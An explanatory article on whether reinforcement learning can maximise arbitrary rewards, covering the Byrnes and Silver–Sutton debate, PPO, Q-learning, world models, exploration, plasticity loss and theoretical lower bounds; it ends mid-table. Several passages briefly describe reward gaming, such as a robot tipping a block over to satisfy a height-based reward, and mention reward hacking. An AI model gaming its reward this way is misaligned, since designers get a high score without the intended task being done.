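# Can reinforcement learning maximise arbitrary rewards in complex environments?

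## What does it mean to maximise an arbitrary reward, and who says it cannot yet be done?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. The program is called the agent, and everything it acts on is called the environment. A designer chooses what earns reward, and the agent has to discover how to get it. In the 2010s this approach produced agents that played Atari video games and the board game Go better than people. In the 2020s AI companies began using it to further train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, after the models have learned from human text.

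In principle, reinforcement learning can maximise any reward the designer picks. Researchers disagree about how far this holds in practice in environments as complex as the real world.

### A grid with nine squares

In a simple example, an agent starts in the top-left corner of a grid with three rows and three columns, and the goal is the bottom-right square. In each environment step, the agent moves up, down, left or right (a move into the outer wall leaves it where it was), and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The rule that produces the reward is called the reward function. Here it gives 1 for entering the goal square and 0 for anything else. A reward that is zero almost everywhere, like this one, is called a sparse reward. Each run, called an episode, ends when the agent reaches the goal or after 20 steps.

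An agent that observes which square it is on has full observation. Under partial observation, it might learn only whether its last move hit a wall. Many squares then look alike, so the agent must work out its position from its memory of earlier moves. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. Under full observation, a policy can be a simple table with one move for each square.

The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, often with later rewards counted for less. A discount factor, written γ and usually just below 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay:

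G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

The shortest route to the goal takes four moves. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, its return is 0 + 0 + 0 + 0.9³ × 1 = 0.729. A six-move route returns 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Without the discount, both routes return 1, so maximising the return does not favour the shorter one.

A value function estimates the return to expect from each square. For an agent that always takes a shortest route, the values are these:

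| | Left | Middle | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top | 0.729 (start) | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| Middle | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Bottom | 0.9 | 1 | goal |

Each number equals the reward for the next step plus 0.9 times the value of the square that step leads to. An agent with these numbers can tell a good move from a bad one long before any reward arrives, because good moves lead to squares with higher numbers.

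If we add a coin in the top-right corner that pays 0.5 and ends the episode, the goal is still the better choice. The coin is two moves away, so it returns 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. With a discount factor of 0.5, the coin is better, because it returns 0.25 and the goal returns only 0.125. Maximising an arbitrary reward means finding the policy with the highest expected return, whatever rewards the designer assigns to the squares and whatever the discount factor. The return is "expected" because most environments involve chance. Finding the best policy is easy on nine squares, since an agent can wander until it has seen everything.

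### The aim, and the claim that nobody has reached it

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a definition of machine intelligence that would cover any goal, so they needed a way to tell the agent what its goal was. They added a channel that carries a single numerical signal, which indicates how good the agent's current situation is. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and the author of a standard textbook on it, describes the field similarly. At a public debate in December 2020, which VentureBeat covered in *Leading computer scientists debate the next steps for AI in 2021*, he said that the goal is "to maximize an arbitrary reward signal" and that, to do it, the agent has to compute a policy, a value function and a model of how the world responds to its actions.

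Steven Byrnes, who works on getting reinforcement learning agents to pursue the goals their makers intend, thinks that no existing algorithm comes close. In April 2025 Byrnes wrote *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a critique of a plan by Sutton and David Silver of DeepMind. Byrnes agrees with them that the powerful AI of the future will consist of reinforcement learning agents, but disagrees about safety. In answer to a reader, Byrnes also described what a good enough algorithm would do. Training with it would produce an agent that understands the world and reaches its goals through long plans built out of smaller ones. The agent would learn to do this from sparse rewards and relatively little data, in a complex and open-ended environment. It could also carry out a plan unlike anything in its experience, such as a moon landing or a prison escape, at the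 first attempt. "Nobody has invented such RL algorithms yet," Byrnes wrote. On this view, the famous successes of reinforcement learning came on problems that do not require such an algorithm.

Another of Byrnes's examples shows how sparse a reward can get. Someone gives an AI an account holding $100,000 and promises to press a reward button if $1 billion can later be withdrawn from it, after a further year of checking for law-breaking and other tricks. Years of decisions then lead to a single reward. The grid's discount factor of 0.9 per step would be useless here, because it shrinks a reward a thousand steps away to about 10⁻⁴⁶ of its size. A factor of 0.999 keeps about 37 per cent, but the agent still has to find out which of the thousand steps mattered.

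Sutton is more confident about how to learn from delayed rewards. When Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), asked how an AI could learn from a start-up that pays off after ten years, Sutton replied that the field understands the matter very well. A value function predicts the distant outcome. When something goes right, the prediction rises, and that increase serves as a reward for the step that caused it, just as a move from 0.81 to 0.9 would in the grid. This doesn't establish whether any current algorithm can learn accurate values when the states are those of a business instead of squares on a grid. In a big world, a learner must apply what it learned in one state to other states, and Sutton conceded to Patel, "We don't have any methods that are good at that."

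Byrnes thinks a better algorithm exists mainly because the human brain learns to do such things within one lifetime, in the real world, with what Byrnes considers a modest amount of computation. This argument works only if the brain is a reinforcement learner in the relevant sense. In the discussion of *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes acknowledges that neuroscientists dispute this, but thinks much of the dispute is about how broadly to define reinforcement learning.

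Byrnes still expects somebody to solve the problem on the way to artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities), because an AI that could not do these things would not be general. This prediction is close to true by definition and does not include a date. Byrnes also distinguishes the inability to maximise a reward from reward hacking, where an agent gets a high reward in a way the designer did not intend.

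### "Reward is enough"

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which Sutton co-wrote, is the best-known statement of optimism about reward maximisation, and it can look like a flat contradiction of Byrnes. It proposes that intelligence and all its associated abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". Its first example is a squirrel that acts to minimise hunger. To do this well, the squirrel has to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose where to hide them, remember the places, and bluff so that other squirrels do not steal them. Nobody needs to reward memory or bluffing separately, because the squirrel already needs both to minimise hunger in its environment. In another example, an agent receives +1 for every round pebble it collects. Silver and colleagues think that in a rich enough world, a great many different rewards would produce much the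 same abilities.

But the hypothesis assumes a successful maximiser and describes what it would be like. Silver and colleagues define a good agent as one that does well at maximising its cumulative reward, "perhaps using as-yet-undiscovered algorithms". They then conjecture that powerful trial-and-error learners placed in complex environments will in practice develop sophisticated intelligence. They support this with a handful of successes, such as AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, which they themselves call far narrower than anything an animal faces. They give no theoretical guarantee on sample efficiency, which is how much experience an agent needs to reach a given return. They also say that artificial environments can be constructed where learning will fail, and they leave the question of how to maximise reward effectively to the rest of the field.

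Silver and colleagues also assume that the agent gets feedback along the way. They list feedback at every step as an advantage of rewards, and they write that learning over long or infinite streams of experience is impossible without intermediate feedback. AlphaZero learned without it, since its reward stayed at 0 until the last move of the game, but a board game is short. In Byrnes's version of the problem, the billion-dollar bank account, the stream is long and the intermediate feedback is missing.

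The two positions are more compatible than they seem. Silver and colleagues hold that maximising reward well in a rich environment would be sufficient for general intelligence, and Byrnes holds that the ability to do so is necessary for it. If both are right, the fact that today's reinforcement learning agents lack general intelligence is a sign that they do not yet maximise reward well in rich environments. Silver and Sutton's 2025 chapter, which Byrnes criticised, still includes the condition that an agent would have to optimise a single reward "with great effectiveness" for that reward to possibly be enough to produce broad ability.

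Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling and colleagues (2022) distinguish this older idea from the similarly named reward-is-enough hypothesis. Sutton's hypothesis concerns which goals a reward can express. A reward could express a goal perfectly even if no known algorithm can maximise it, as may be true of the bank account.

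The main published reply to Silver and colleagues also mostly concerns what a reward can express. In *Scalar Reward is Not Enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2023) argue that intelligence involves trading off conflicting objectives, such as satisfying hunger and avoiding pain, and that combining these into one weighted sum limits the solutions an agent can find. They would give the agent a separate reward for each objective, and they point out that a single reward is the special case with one objective. Even if a single reward were enough to produce general intelligence, they think maximising it without restraint would be dangerous.

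### Four ways to read the claim

Evidence that settles one version of "it cannot yet be done" may not touch another, and the versions differ in four respects.

Whether reinforcement learning can maximise arbitrary rewards depends partly on which rewards and environments are meant. It cannot yet do so for every reward in every environment, but the reason is uninteresting. Suppose a keypad gives a reward of 1 for the correct twenty-digit code and 0 for every other code. Wrong guesses give no hint about the right code, so any learner making a thousand guesses a second would need more than a billion years on average to find it. Theorists have worst-case proofs for much broader classes of environment, but Silver and colleagues write about natural environments, which have regularities that a learner can exploit. Byrnes's examples also come from the real world, so the keypad proves little about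 their dispute.

The answer also depends on what counts as success. An agent that settles for the coin in the grid gets 0.45 when it could have had 0.729, a clear shortfall. Nobody knows what perfect play in Go looks like, so researchers judge a program by which opponents it beats. Silver and colleagues ask only that an agent perform well with limited memory and computing time. Byrnes, in *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (2026), likewise grants that these algorithms do not optimise reward perfectly. Looking for a final answer may even be a mistake. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), researchers from New York University and Google DeepMind object to the field's habit of treating learning as finding the solution to a task rather than as adaptation. If the environment keeps changing, a policy that was once the best may stop working well.

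Prior knowledge is where I would expect most talking at cross purposes.

Learning from scratch means starting from random weights, with no human data. AlphaZero did this, and Byrnes, in the discussion of *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026), notes that its 72-hour training runs took it past everything that chess and Go players had worked out over centuries. Byrnes says that language models instead imitate human text to absorb what people have already worked out, and that reinforcement learning then adjusts the result. By Byrnes's standard, a really effective algorithm could start from random weights and produce an agent able to found and run an innovative billion-dollar business. Silver and colleagues also allow for innate knowledge, because some environments demand it. A new-born gazelle, for example, has to run from a lion before it has had any chance to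 learn about lions.

Patel argued to Sutton that imitation gives a model a head start, because the model gets some early answers right and reinforcement learning can reward them. Sutton replied that methods built on human knowledge have always lost in the end to methods that learn from experience and scale with computation. This argument from the field's history does not show that an agent with a head start fails to maximise its reward.

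Byrnes contrasts a person, who learns to drive with minimal instruction and a week of practice, with self-driving cars, which by his count took dozens of experts, 15 years and $5 billion. A commenter objected that the person also brings an evolved visual system and years of everyday experience, and drives on roads that people have redesigned for human drivers. When *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* raised a similar objection, Byrnes agreed that the two cases are not alike, but said he meant the comparison only to show that general AI does not exist yet. Human drivers are evidence only that fast learning is possible after a great deal of earlier learning.

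The last issue is how much experience the agent is allowed. With unlimited experience, it can solve the original grid by brute force. A policy assigns one of four moves to each of eight squares, which makes 4⁸ = 65,536 policies, and trying each of them for one episode takes at most 1.3 million steps and is certain to find the best. On a ten-by-ten grid, the same method faces about 4 × 10⁵⁹ policies. Better algorithms solve grids of that size easily, but the amount of experience needed becomes an issue again in any environment too large to explore in full. Byrnes's description includes "relatively little data", whereas Silver and colleagues promise nothing about the amount. An agent that learned to run a company after ten thousand simulated lifetimes of practice would be a good example for *Reward is enough*, but would still fall short of the algorithm that Byrnes says nobody has invented.

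## How do current algorithms raise reward, and where do they stall?

On the nine-square grid, an agent could try every policy and keep the best one. In a large environment, it has to improve its current policy using the experience it gains by following that policy. Current algorithms do this in three main ways: they adjust the policy directly, they learn what each action is worth, or they learn a model of the environment and practise inside it. In all three, neural networks replace the grid's tables. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which change during training.

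### Adjusting the policy

A policy network takes in an observation and puts out a probability for each action. The agent plays some episodes by sampling from these probabilities, then changes the weights so that actions that turned out well become more likely. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a common estimate of the direction in which to change them, the policy gradient:

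ĝ = average over sampled steps of [∇ log π(a|s) × Â]

Here π(a|s) is the probability the policy gives action a in state s, and ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction of change in the weights that raises this probability fastest. Â estimates the advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than the policy's usual result from that state. The formula doesn't require knowing how the environment works or why a reward arrived, so it applies to any reward function. Replacing Â with the raw return would keep the gradient estimate right on average but make it much noisier.

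The data come from the old policy, so a large change to the policy makes them misleading. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the most widely used algorithm of this kind, therefore limits each change. It compares the new probability of an action with the old one, ρ = π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s), and maximises the objective set out in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017):

L = average of min(ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Â)

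The clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, raising the probability of a good action by more than 20 per cent does not increase the objective any further.

Suppose an untrained agent at the start of the grid gives each of the four moves a probability of 0.25, and its value estimate for that square is 0.4. It moves right and happens to reach the goal by a shortest route, for a return of 0.729, so the advantage is 0.729 − 0.4 = 0.329. The policy stores a preference for each move and turns these into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. The gradient of log π is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 for the chosen move and −0.25 for each of the others. With a learning rate of 1, the preference for moving right rises by 0.75 × 0.329 = 0.247, and each of the other three falls by 0.082. This raises the probability of moving right from 0.25 to 0.317.

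The ratio ρ is now 1.27, past the limit of 1.2, so this step contributes no gradient on the next pass over the same data. *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (Beukman, Khetarpal et al., 2026) points out that clipping stops further movement but does not undo an overshoot. The paper describes PPO as two loops. In the outer loop, the current policy collects a batch of experience from many copies of the environment at once. In the inner loop, the algorithm makes several passes over that batch in small pieces, then discards it. Most versions of PPO also add an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping the action probabilities spread out so that the agent keeps trying different actions.

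### Learning what actions are worth

Q-learning estimates a number Q(s, a) for each action in each state, namely the return to expect after taking that action and acting as well as possible from then on. After each step, it moves the estimate part of the way towards a better-informed one:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ is the new state, and α sets how far each update moves the estimate. In the grid example, all estimates start at 0, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. When the agent first steps from the bottom-middle square into the goal, the estimate for that move becomes 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. When it later steps from the bottom-left square to the bottom-middle one, it receives no reward, but the estimate for that move still rises to 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.5) = 0.225. The reward thus affects estimates further from the goal, one step back per update. With repetition, the two estimates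 approach 1 and 0.9.

The update works whichever policy chose the action, so Q-learning is "off-policy" and can reuse old experience that PPO would discard. But with a neural network, the target of each update depends on the network being updated. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists the resulting problems, including moving targets and errors that cause further errors. Two standard techniques help. A replay buffer stores past steps and mixes them during training, and a target network, a slowly changing copy of the main network, supplies the targets. Soft actor-critic (SAC), common in robotics, combines Q estimates with a policy network and rewards the policy for staying random.

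### Practising in a learned world

*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes Dreamer, an agent made of three neural networks. The world model compresses each observation into a short code and learns to predict the next code, the next reward and whether the episode will continue. The critic estimates returns, and the actor chooses actions. Starting from a past situation, the actor and the world model generate an imagined run of 16 steps, and the actor learns from these runs with a policy gradient. Only the world model's training data must come from the real environment.

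Dreamer's discount factor is 0.997, so rewards hundreds of steps ahead still matter. If rewards arrived evenly, the 16 steps Dreamer imagines would carry about 5 per cent of the total weight, and the rest would have to come from the critic's estimate. With one configuration, Dreamer beat specialised algorithms across more than 150 tasks, and it was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in *Minecraft* from scratch.

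Other programs use a model to search ahead before each move, as AlphaZero does with the rules of chess. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018) describes a 2012 result in which simulated robots were controlled well, without any training, by planning inside the physics simulator, a perfect model of their world. A learned model's accuracy, however, is limited by the experience it was trained on.

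### When nothing earns a reward

All of these methods need some reward to learn from. If every sampled episode returns zero and the value estimates are also zero, then every advantage is zero, and so is the policy gradient. The Q-learning update adds α(0 + γ × 0 − 0), which is also zero. A world model trained on the same data will learn to predict zero reward for every action.

The agent then acts more or less at random until it happens to find a reward. If the reward requires one particular sequence of 20 moves, with four choices at each, the agent finds it about once in a trillion episodes. An entropy bonus keeps the agent's behaviour varied but doesn't guide it towards the reward. An agent that steps at random in an open space drifts only about 100 steps from its starting point in 10,000 moves, because most of its moves cancel out.

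Many algorithms rescale their returns or advantages to a standard size, which amplifies noise when rewards are almost absent. Hafner and colleagues found that this can stall exploration. Dreamer scales down large returns but leaves small ones unchanged, so its entropy bonus dominates until the agent finds a real reward.

### When the reward comes late

An agent that finds a distant reward must still work out which of its actions led to it, which is known as the credit assignment problem. Discounting also shrinks the weight of distant rewards. A reward 10,000 steps away has a weight of about 0.00005 with a discount factor of 0.999, and about 0.007 with a factor of 0.9995.

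Without discounting, a delayed reward counts in full, but the return also includes random variation from every other step. Suppose that each of 10,000 steps adds an independent random amount to the return, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The return then has a standard deviation of 10. If one early action raises the average return by 1, the agent needs about 800 episodes with that action and 800 without it before the difference reaches two standard errors. Evaluating that one action therefore takes about 16 million environment steps, although the same episodes can also help evaluate others.

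A good value function shortens the wait for feedback, as Sutton argued about the ten-year start-up, but the agent has to learn that function from the same late and noisy rewards. If it learns step by step, as in Q-learning, information about a reward has to pass back through thousands of estimates, each with its own error. PPO and Dreamer both compromise by using a setting, λ, to blend short look-aheads, which are affected by errors in the value estimate, with long ones, which are affected by noise in the rewards received.

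A designer can also lower the discount factor to make learning easier, but this changes the task. On the grid, a discount factor of 0.5 made the coin a better choice than the goal.

### When the policy settles too early

Agents also get stuck when rewards are plentiful. Irpan describes a simulated two-legged robot, HalfCheetah, that was rewarded for its forward speed. One agent learned to shuffle along on its back. Irpan guesses that falling forward first gave more reward than standing still, that a flip then gave a little more, and that once the robot was upside down, learning to move that way was easier than learning to get up and run. An agent's data come from its current policy, so an agent that always lies on its back collects almost no evidence about running.

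Beukman and colleagues found plateaus with a different cause. They treat each round of PPO as one step of a noisy search. The step size is how far the policy moves between rounds, and the noise comes from judging the policy on a limited batch of experience. If the steps are too large for the amount of noise, the policy keeps jumping around a good solution without settling on it.

Researchers trained agents to control 512 different simulated robot bodies. Agents whose performance had plateaued were still making large changes to their policies. When the researchers reloaded a stalled agent and kept it closer to its earlier policies, it began improving at once and eventually matched agents trained that way from the start. Loosening this constraint on a good agent made its performance fall to the plateau. Tuning the learning rate could not make up for policy updates that were too large.

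More copies of the environment help by making batches less noisy and PPO's steps smaller. Beukman and colleagues tried this on Kinetix, an endless supply of randomly generated two-dimensional physics puzzles. Agents trained with the standard set-up stopped improving before 10 billion steps and then got worse. With over a million copies, 512 times as many, on 128 graphics processors, agents kept improving up to a trillion steps.

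This is good evidence that scaling up can overcome some plateaus. But the analysis covers only dense rewards, where a small change in behaviour makes a small change in the return. More copies average out the noise in an existing signal and find rare rewards sooner. Even so, finding the one-in-a-trillion sequence of 20 moves would take about 22 trillion steps on average, more than twenty times as many as the whole Kinetix run.

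### When the network stops learning

A network can also lose plasticity, its ability to keep learning. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Sutton and colleagues (2024) trained PPO to make a simulated four-legged "ant" walk in an unchanging environment. The agent improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million it was failing in every episode. Most of the network's units had gone dormant. L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, reduced the damage. The best results came from combining a little L2 regularisation with continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting a tiny fraction of the least-used units to random values. Dohare and colleagues concluded that lasting learning needs a random component as well as gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting weights.

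In *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Juliani and Ash (2024) trained PPO agents to collect jewels in small mazes, with 100 new mazes in each of ten rounds. Agents that kept their weights between rounds did worse in later rounds than agents that started each round from scratch, even though all the mazes came from the same distribution. Several remedies from other kinds of training, including resetting the final layer, did not reliably help. The remedies that worked best continually pulled the weights back towards their initial distribution.

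Exploration can itself cause plasticity loss, in which a network becomes less able to learn from new data. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with very sparse rewards, each new room changes what the agent sees. When Juliani and Ash added their remedies for plasticity loss to an agent built to explore that game, its score rose.

More recent work suggests that the link also runs the other way. For continuous actions, such as the force on a joint, PPO usually draws each action from a bell curve whose standard deviation, σ, sets how much the agent explores. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, proved under fairly mild conditions that as σ shrinks, the gradients grow at least in proportion to 1/σ and the curvature of the objective in proportion to 1/σ². As a result, updates that were once safe become too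 large.

They then tested the ant again on ground whose friction changes every 2 million steps. They recorded how σ changed under L2 regularisation and made it follow the same schedule in ordinary PPO, without L2. This did about as well as PPO with L2. When they ran the final policies without random variation, continual backpropagation scored about 20 per cent lower than either. Scaling the updates by σ² prevented the collapse but left the reward at just over 2,000, while other methods reached about 4,000. On a real robot arm with one joint locked, resetting σ to its starting value before retraining raised the average score from about −0.01 to 0.045, where 0.1 would be perfect.

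In PPO agents that sample actions from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, much of the network's apparent inability to learn arose because the agent had stopped exploring. This cannot explain every case. Dohare and colleagues saw the same decline in image classifiers, which have no σ, and Juliani and Ash saw it in agents that choose from a discrete set of actions.

Off-policy agents have a similar problem. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) trained SAC on three simulated robot tasks and added random noise to its observations. Resetting all the networks every 200,000 steps helped on the two harder tasks, and its relative advantage grew with the noise. In the hardest settings, however, agents failed mainly because their value estimates became unstable, rather than because they gradually lost plasticity.

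### What the remedies cost

Reinitialising network weights and using larger batches keep an agent learning once it has a reward signal. When rewards are missing or distant, researchers use other methods, which require different amounts of prior knowledge about the task.

Retrying requires almost no such knowledge. In *Emergence of Exploration in Policy gradient reinforcement learning via Retrying*, Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026) start from the idea that trying something new is worthwhile only if there will be another chance to use what it reveals. They score a policy by the best of several attempts instead of the average attempt, so exploration follows from the objective without a separate bonus. Suppose that one of two levers gives a reward of 1 and the agent is 75 per cent sure that it is the left one. With one pull, always choosing left is best and averages 0.75. With two pulls,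 of which only the better counts, always choosing left still averages 0.75, but choosing left with a probability of 0.75 on each pull averages 0.81.

Retrying from the same state requires a simulator that can return to a saved moment, and playing out every attempt takes a lot of computation. Nishimori and colleagues instead estimated the value of the alternatives with a learned Q function and built this into PPO. Their formula also allows fractional numbers of attempts, and 1.2 to 1.4 worked best. On four simplified Atari games, with 10 million steps and ten runs for each method, their method beat PPO with an entropy bonus. On Craftax, a much larger survival game, it reached 11.87 per cent of the maximum reward after a billion steps, compared with 9.31 per cent for ordinary PPO and between 11.66 and 11.85 per cent for PPO with an entropy bonus. On Craftax, then, the method could replace a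 well-tuned entropy bonus but did not clearly improve on it. It also can't help when all returns and all Q estimates are zero, because the best of several attempts is then zero as well.

A curiosity bonus rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states, which gives it a signal to learn from before it finds any real reward. In one popular version, random network distillation, a network learns to predict the output of a second network with fixed random weights. Its predictions are poor for observations unlike those it has trained on, and the size of the error is the bonus. This method requires training extra networks and adds a second reward that can conflict with the first. The designer needs to know little about the task, but has to assume that novelty leads towards reward. That is a reasonable assumption in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the agent has to pass through new rooms to score. On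 Craftax, adding the curiosity bonus to PPO with an entropy bonus raised the result only from 11.66 to 11.68 per cent. These results fit Irpan's 2018 claim that no exploration trick worked consistently across environments.

Hierarchical methods address delayed rewards by splitting decisions between two policies. An upper policy picks a subgoal, such as fetching a key, and a lower policy chooses the individual moves that achieve it. If each subgoal takes 100 steps, a reward 10,000 steps away is only 100 decisions away for the upper policy, and a discount factor of 0.999 per decision keeps about 90 per cent of it. Byrnes's requirements for a good enough algorithm also include building long plans out of smaller ones. Choosing the subgoals is difficult. If a person lists them, that person has supplied much of the plan. An agent that must discover them has the same lack of rewards to guide its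 search, and changes in its lower policy keep altering the results of the upper policy's choices.

Reward shaping adds rewards for progress, so the designer has to know what progress looks like. Irpan describes a robot that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Part of its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the robot learned to tip the block over. Careful tuning can fix such errors, but it takes time, and designers have to repeat it for each new task.

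One form of shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. It gives every state a progress score Φ, with 0 for the end of an episode, and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward at each step. Over an episode, the discounted added terms sum to −Φ(start), which is the same for every policy. On the grid, the ideal Φ would be the table of values, but finding that table already requires solving the task.

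Demonstrations bring in the most knowledge, because somebody has to complete the task first. An off-policy algorithm can put the demonstrated steps into its replay buffer and learn from their rewards immediately. *FlashRFCL* (Choi, Tao and Christensen, 2026) combines this with a reverse curriculum, which starts training from states near the end of a demonstration, where even an unskilled agent will sometimes succeed. Once the agent has succeeded in ten episodes from one starting point, that point moves four steps earlier, until it reaches the beginning of the demonstration. A forward curriculum then trains the agent from other starting positions, favouring those where it succeeds only some of the time.

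The researchers tested the method on 14 simulated robot tasks, including stacking cubes, inserting a peg and having a humanoid put an apple in a bowl. The reward was 1 for success and 0 otherwise. With one demonstration per task, the method's average success rate came close to 100 per cent within an hour, which none of the three rival methods managed. The success rate fell only slightly when the demonstrations contained only states, not actions. The choice of algorithm mattered more, as the method worked with a fast version of SAC but failed completely with PPO, perhaps because PPO cannot store its rare early successes and learn from them again.

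These results show that an agent can learn to reach a sparse reward if it is shown a path to it and the simulator can start from any point on that path. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that such resets are usually possible only in simulation. Applying this approach to Byrnes's $1 billion account would require a full record of how someone had already made the money, and a way to reset the economy to any day in that record.

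## What does theory say about which rewards can be maximised?

Suppose again that only one sequence of 20 moves earns a reward, with four choices at each move. There are 4²⁰ sequences, or about 1.1 trillion. An agent that never repeats a sequence has an even chance of finding the right one after trying half of them, which takes about 11 trillion environment steps.

In environments without randomness, no algorithm can do better in every case than trying action sequences in a shuffled order. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) proved this in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, for any number of actions A and any episode length T. Trying sequences in a shuffled order gives at least an even chance of finding the best policy within T × Aᵀ/2 steps. For any algorithm, there is some environment in which it needs at least that many steps, give or take one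 episode, to have an even chance.

The proof uses Aᵀ environments that differ only in which sequence earns the reward. An agent observes the same things in all of them until the last move of an episode. An episode that ends with 0 rules out one environment and reveals nothing about the rest, so even a clever algorithm has no basis for choosing among the remaining sequences.

In these environments, every sequence of moves leads to a different state. On a grid, by contrast, different routes can lead to the same square, so an agent that recognises the square can reuse what it learned there. If there is no randomness, the R-MAX algorithm, which seeks out untried actions, needs at most S × A × T steps to learn to maximise reward, where S is the number of states, A is the number of actions available in each state and T is the number of moves in an episode. On a ten-by-ten grid with four actions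 per square and 20-move episodes, that is 8,000 steps.

*On the Learnability of General Reinforcement-learning Objectives* (Yang, 2025) describes the standard guarantee for environments with finitely many states. Algorithms exist that will, with high probability, find a policy close to the best one for any reward function, as long as the discount factor is below 1 or the episodes have a fixed length. But the experience required grows with the number of states, and there are more possible camera images alone than any agent could ever see.

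### When a short description is not enough

In a large environment, an agent has to estimate the value of states it has never visited from their resemblance to others. The simplest way is to describe each action in each state by a list of d numbers, called features, and to assume that the best policy's action values are a weighted sum of them:

Q*(s, a) = θ₁φ₁(s, a) + θ₂φ₂(s, a) + … + θ_dφ_d(s, a)

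The agent knows the features φ and has to find the weights θ. In ordinary statistics this problem is linear regression, which needs little data and computation. One might hope an agent could find the weights about as easily, however many states there are.

Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, proved that an agent can need a very large number of samples to maximise reward, even when the optimal action values are a linear function of known features. In the worst case, the number of samples grows exponentially with the number of features or with the length of the episode, whichever gives the smaller number, even if the agent has a simulator in which it can try any action from any state.

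Weisz and colleagues' proof uses a problem with one good action among a great many. A space of d dimensions can hold exponentially many directions that are nearly at right angles to one another, though only d that are exactly so. They give each state that many actions, use a different direction as each action's features, and set the weights equal to the direction of one secret action. The other actions then have almost identical values, so trying them reveals very little about which action is the secret one. Rewards come only at the last step, where they are noisy and the secret action's advantage is exponentially small.

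One remedy is to assume that the best action always beats the second-best by a clear margin, which makes learning efficient with a simulator. Wang, Wang and Kakade (2021), in *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap*, showed that this assumption does not help an agent that has to play every episode from the beginning. In their example, every action has at least an even chance of sending the agent to a dead end. The agent learns about the secret action only by taking it or by reaching the last step without hitting the dead end. In a 30-step episode, the chance of getting that far is less than one in 500 million. A simulator removes the difficulty because it can start the agent at the last step, much as a reverse curriculum starts a robot near the end of a demonstration.

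In both examples, the number of actions must grow exponentially with the number of features. With the constants in Wang and colleagues' proof, 10,000 features allow about 10¹⁵ actions. A game controller has far fewer, but an agent that writes a whole paragraph as one action has that many.

With only a few actions, the obstacle can be computing time instead. *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2023) studies environments with three actions, predictable transitions and noisy rewards, where the best policy's state values and action values are both linear in the features. Some algorithms need only a modest number of samples in these environments. But the paper shows that, under a standard assumption, no algorithm can do the necessary computation in much less than exponential time.

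They did this by turning a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into an environment. Solving the puzzle means finding a setting of true-or-false variables that satisfies a long list of conditions, each involving three variables. Each state in the environment is one setting of the variables, and the agent's moves change them. The final reward is random, and its average depends on how close the agent came to a solution and how many changes it made. If the agent has not solved the puzzle, its chance of a reward is so small that it will see only zeros unless it plays exponentially many episodes, so the reward doesn't help it find a solution. Any algorithm that quickly learned to earn a high reward would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

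The assumption is that 3-SAT takes exponential time even for algorithms that use randomness. This is stronger than the conjecture P ≠ NP, which has not been publicly proved. On 28 November, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported that AI systems might have made secret breakthroughs, but still treated a solution as hypothetical. Five days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic version of the conjecture. VP ≠ VNP has been considered a "warmup" for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s, according to *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026). A surprise proof that P = NP could overturn the results about computing time, but not the results about samples, which don't depend on such conjectures.

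### Assumptions that make learning efficient

Theorists have found several conditions under which the experience required grows only polynomially, meaning no faster than a fixed power of the number of features and the episode length. In all the conditions in this table, the agent knows the features in advance.

| What is true of the environment | Experience needed in the worst case |
| --- | --- |
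| The best policy's action values are linear in the features | Exponential, even with a simulator |
| As above, and the best action leads by a clear margin | Exponential without a simulator, polynomial with one |
| The best policy's action values are linear, and neither moves nor rewards involve chance | Polynomial |
| Every policy's action values are linear | Polynomial with a simulator |
| Rewards and the probabilities of each next state are linear | Polynomial |

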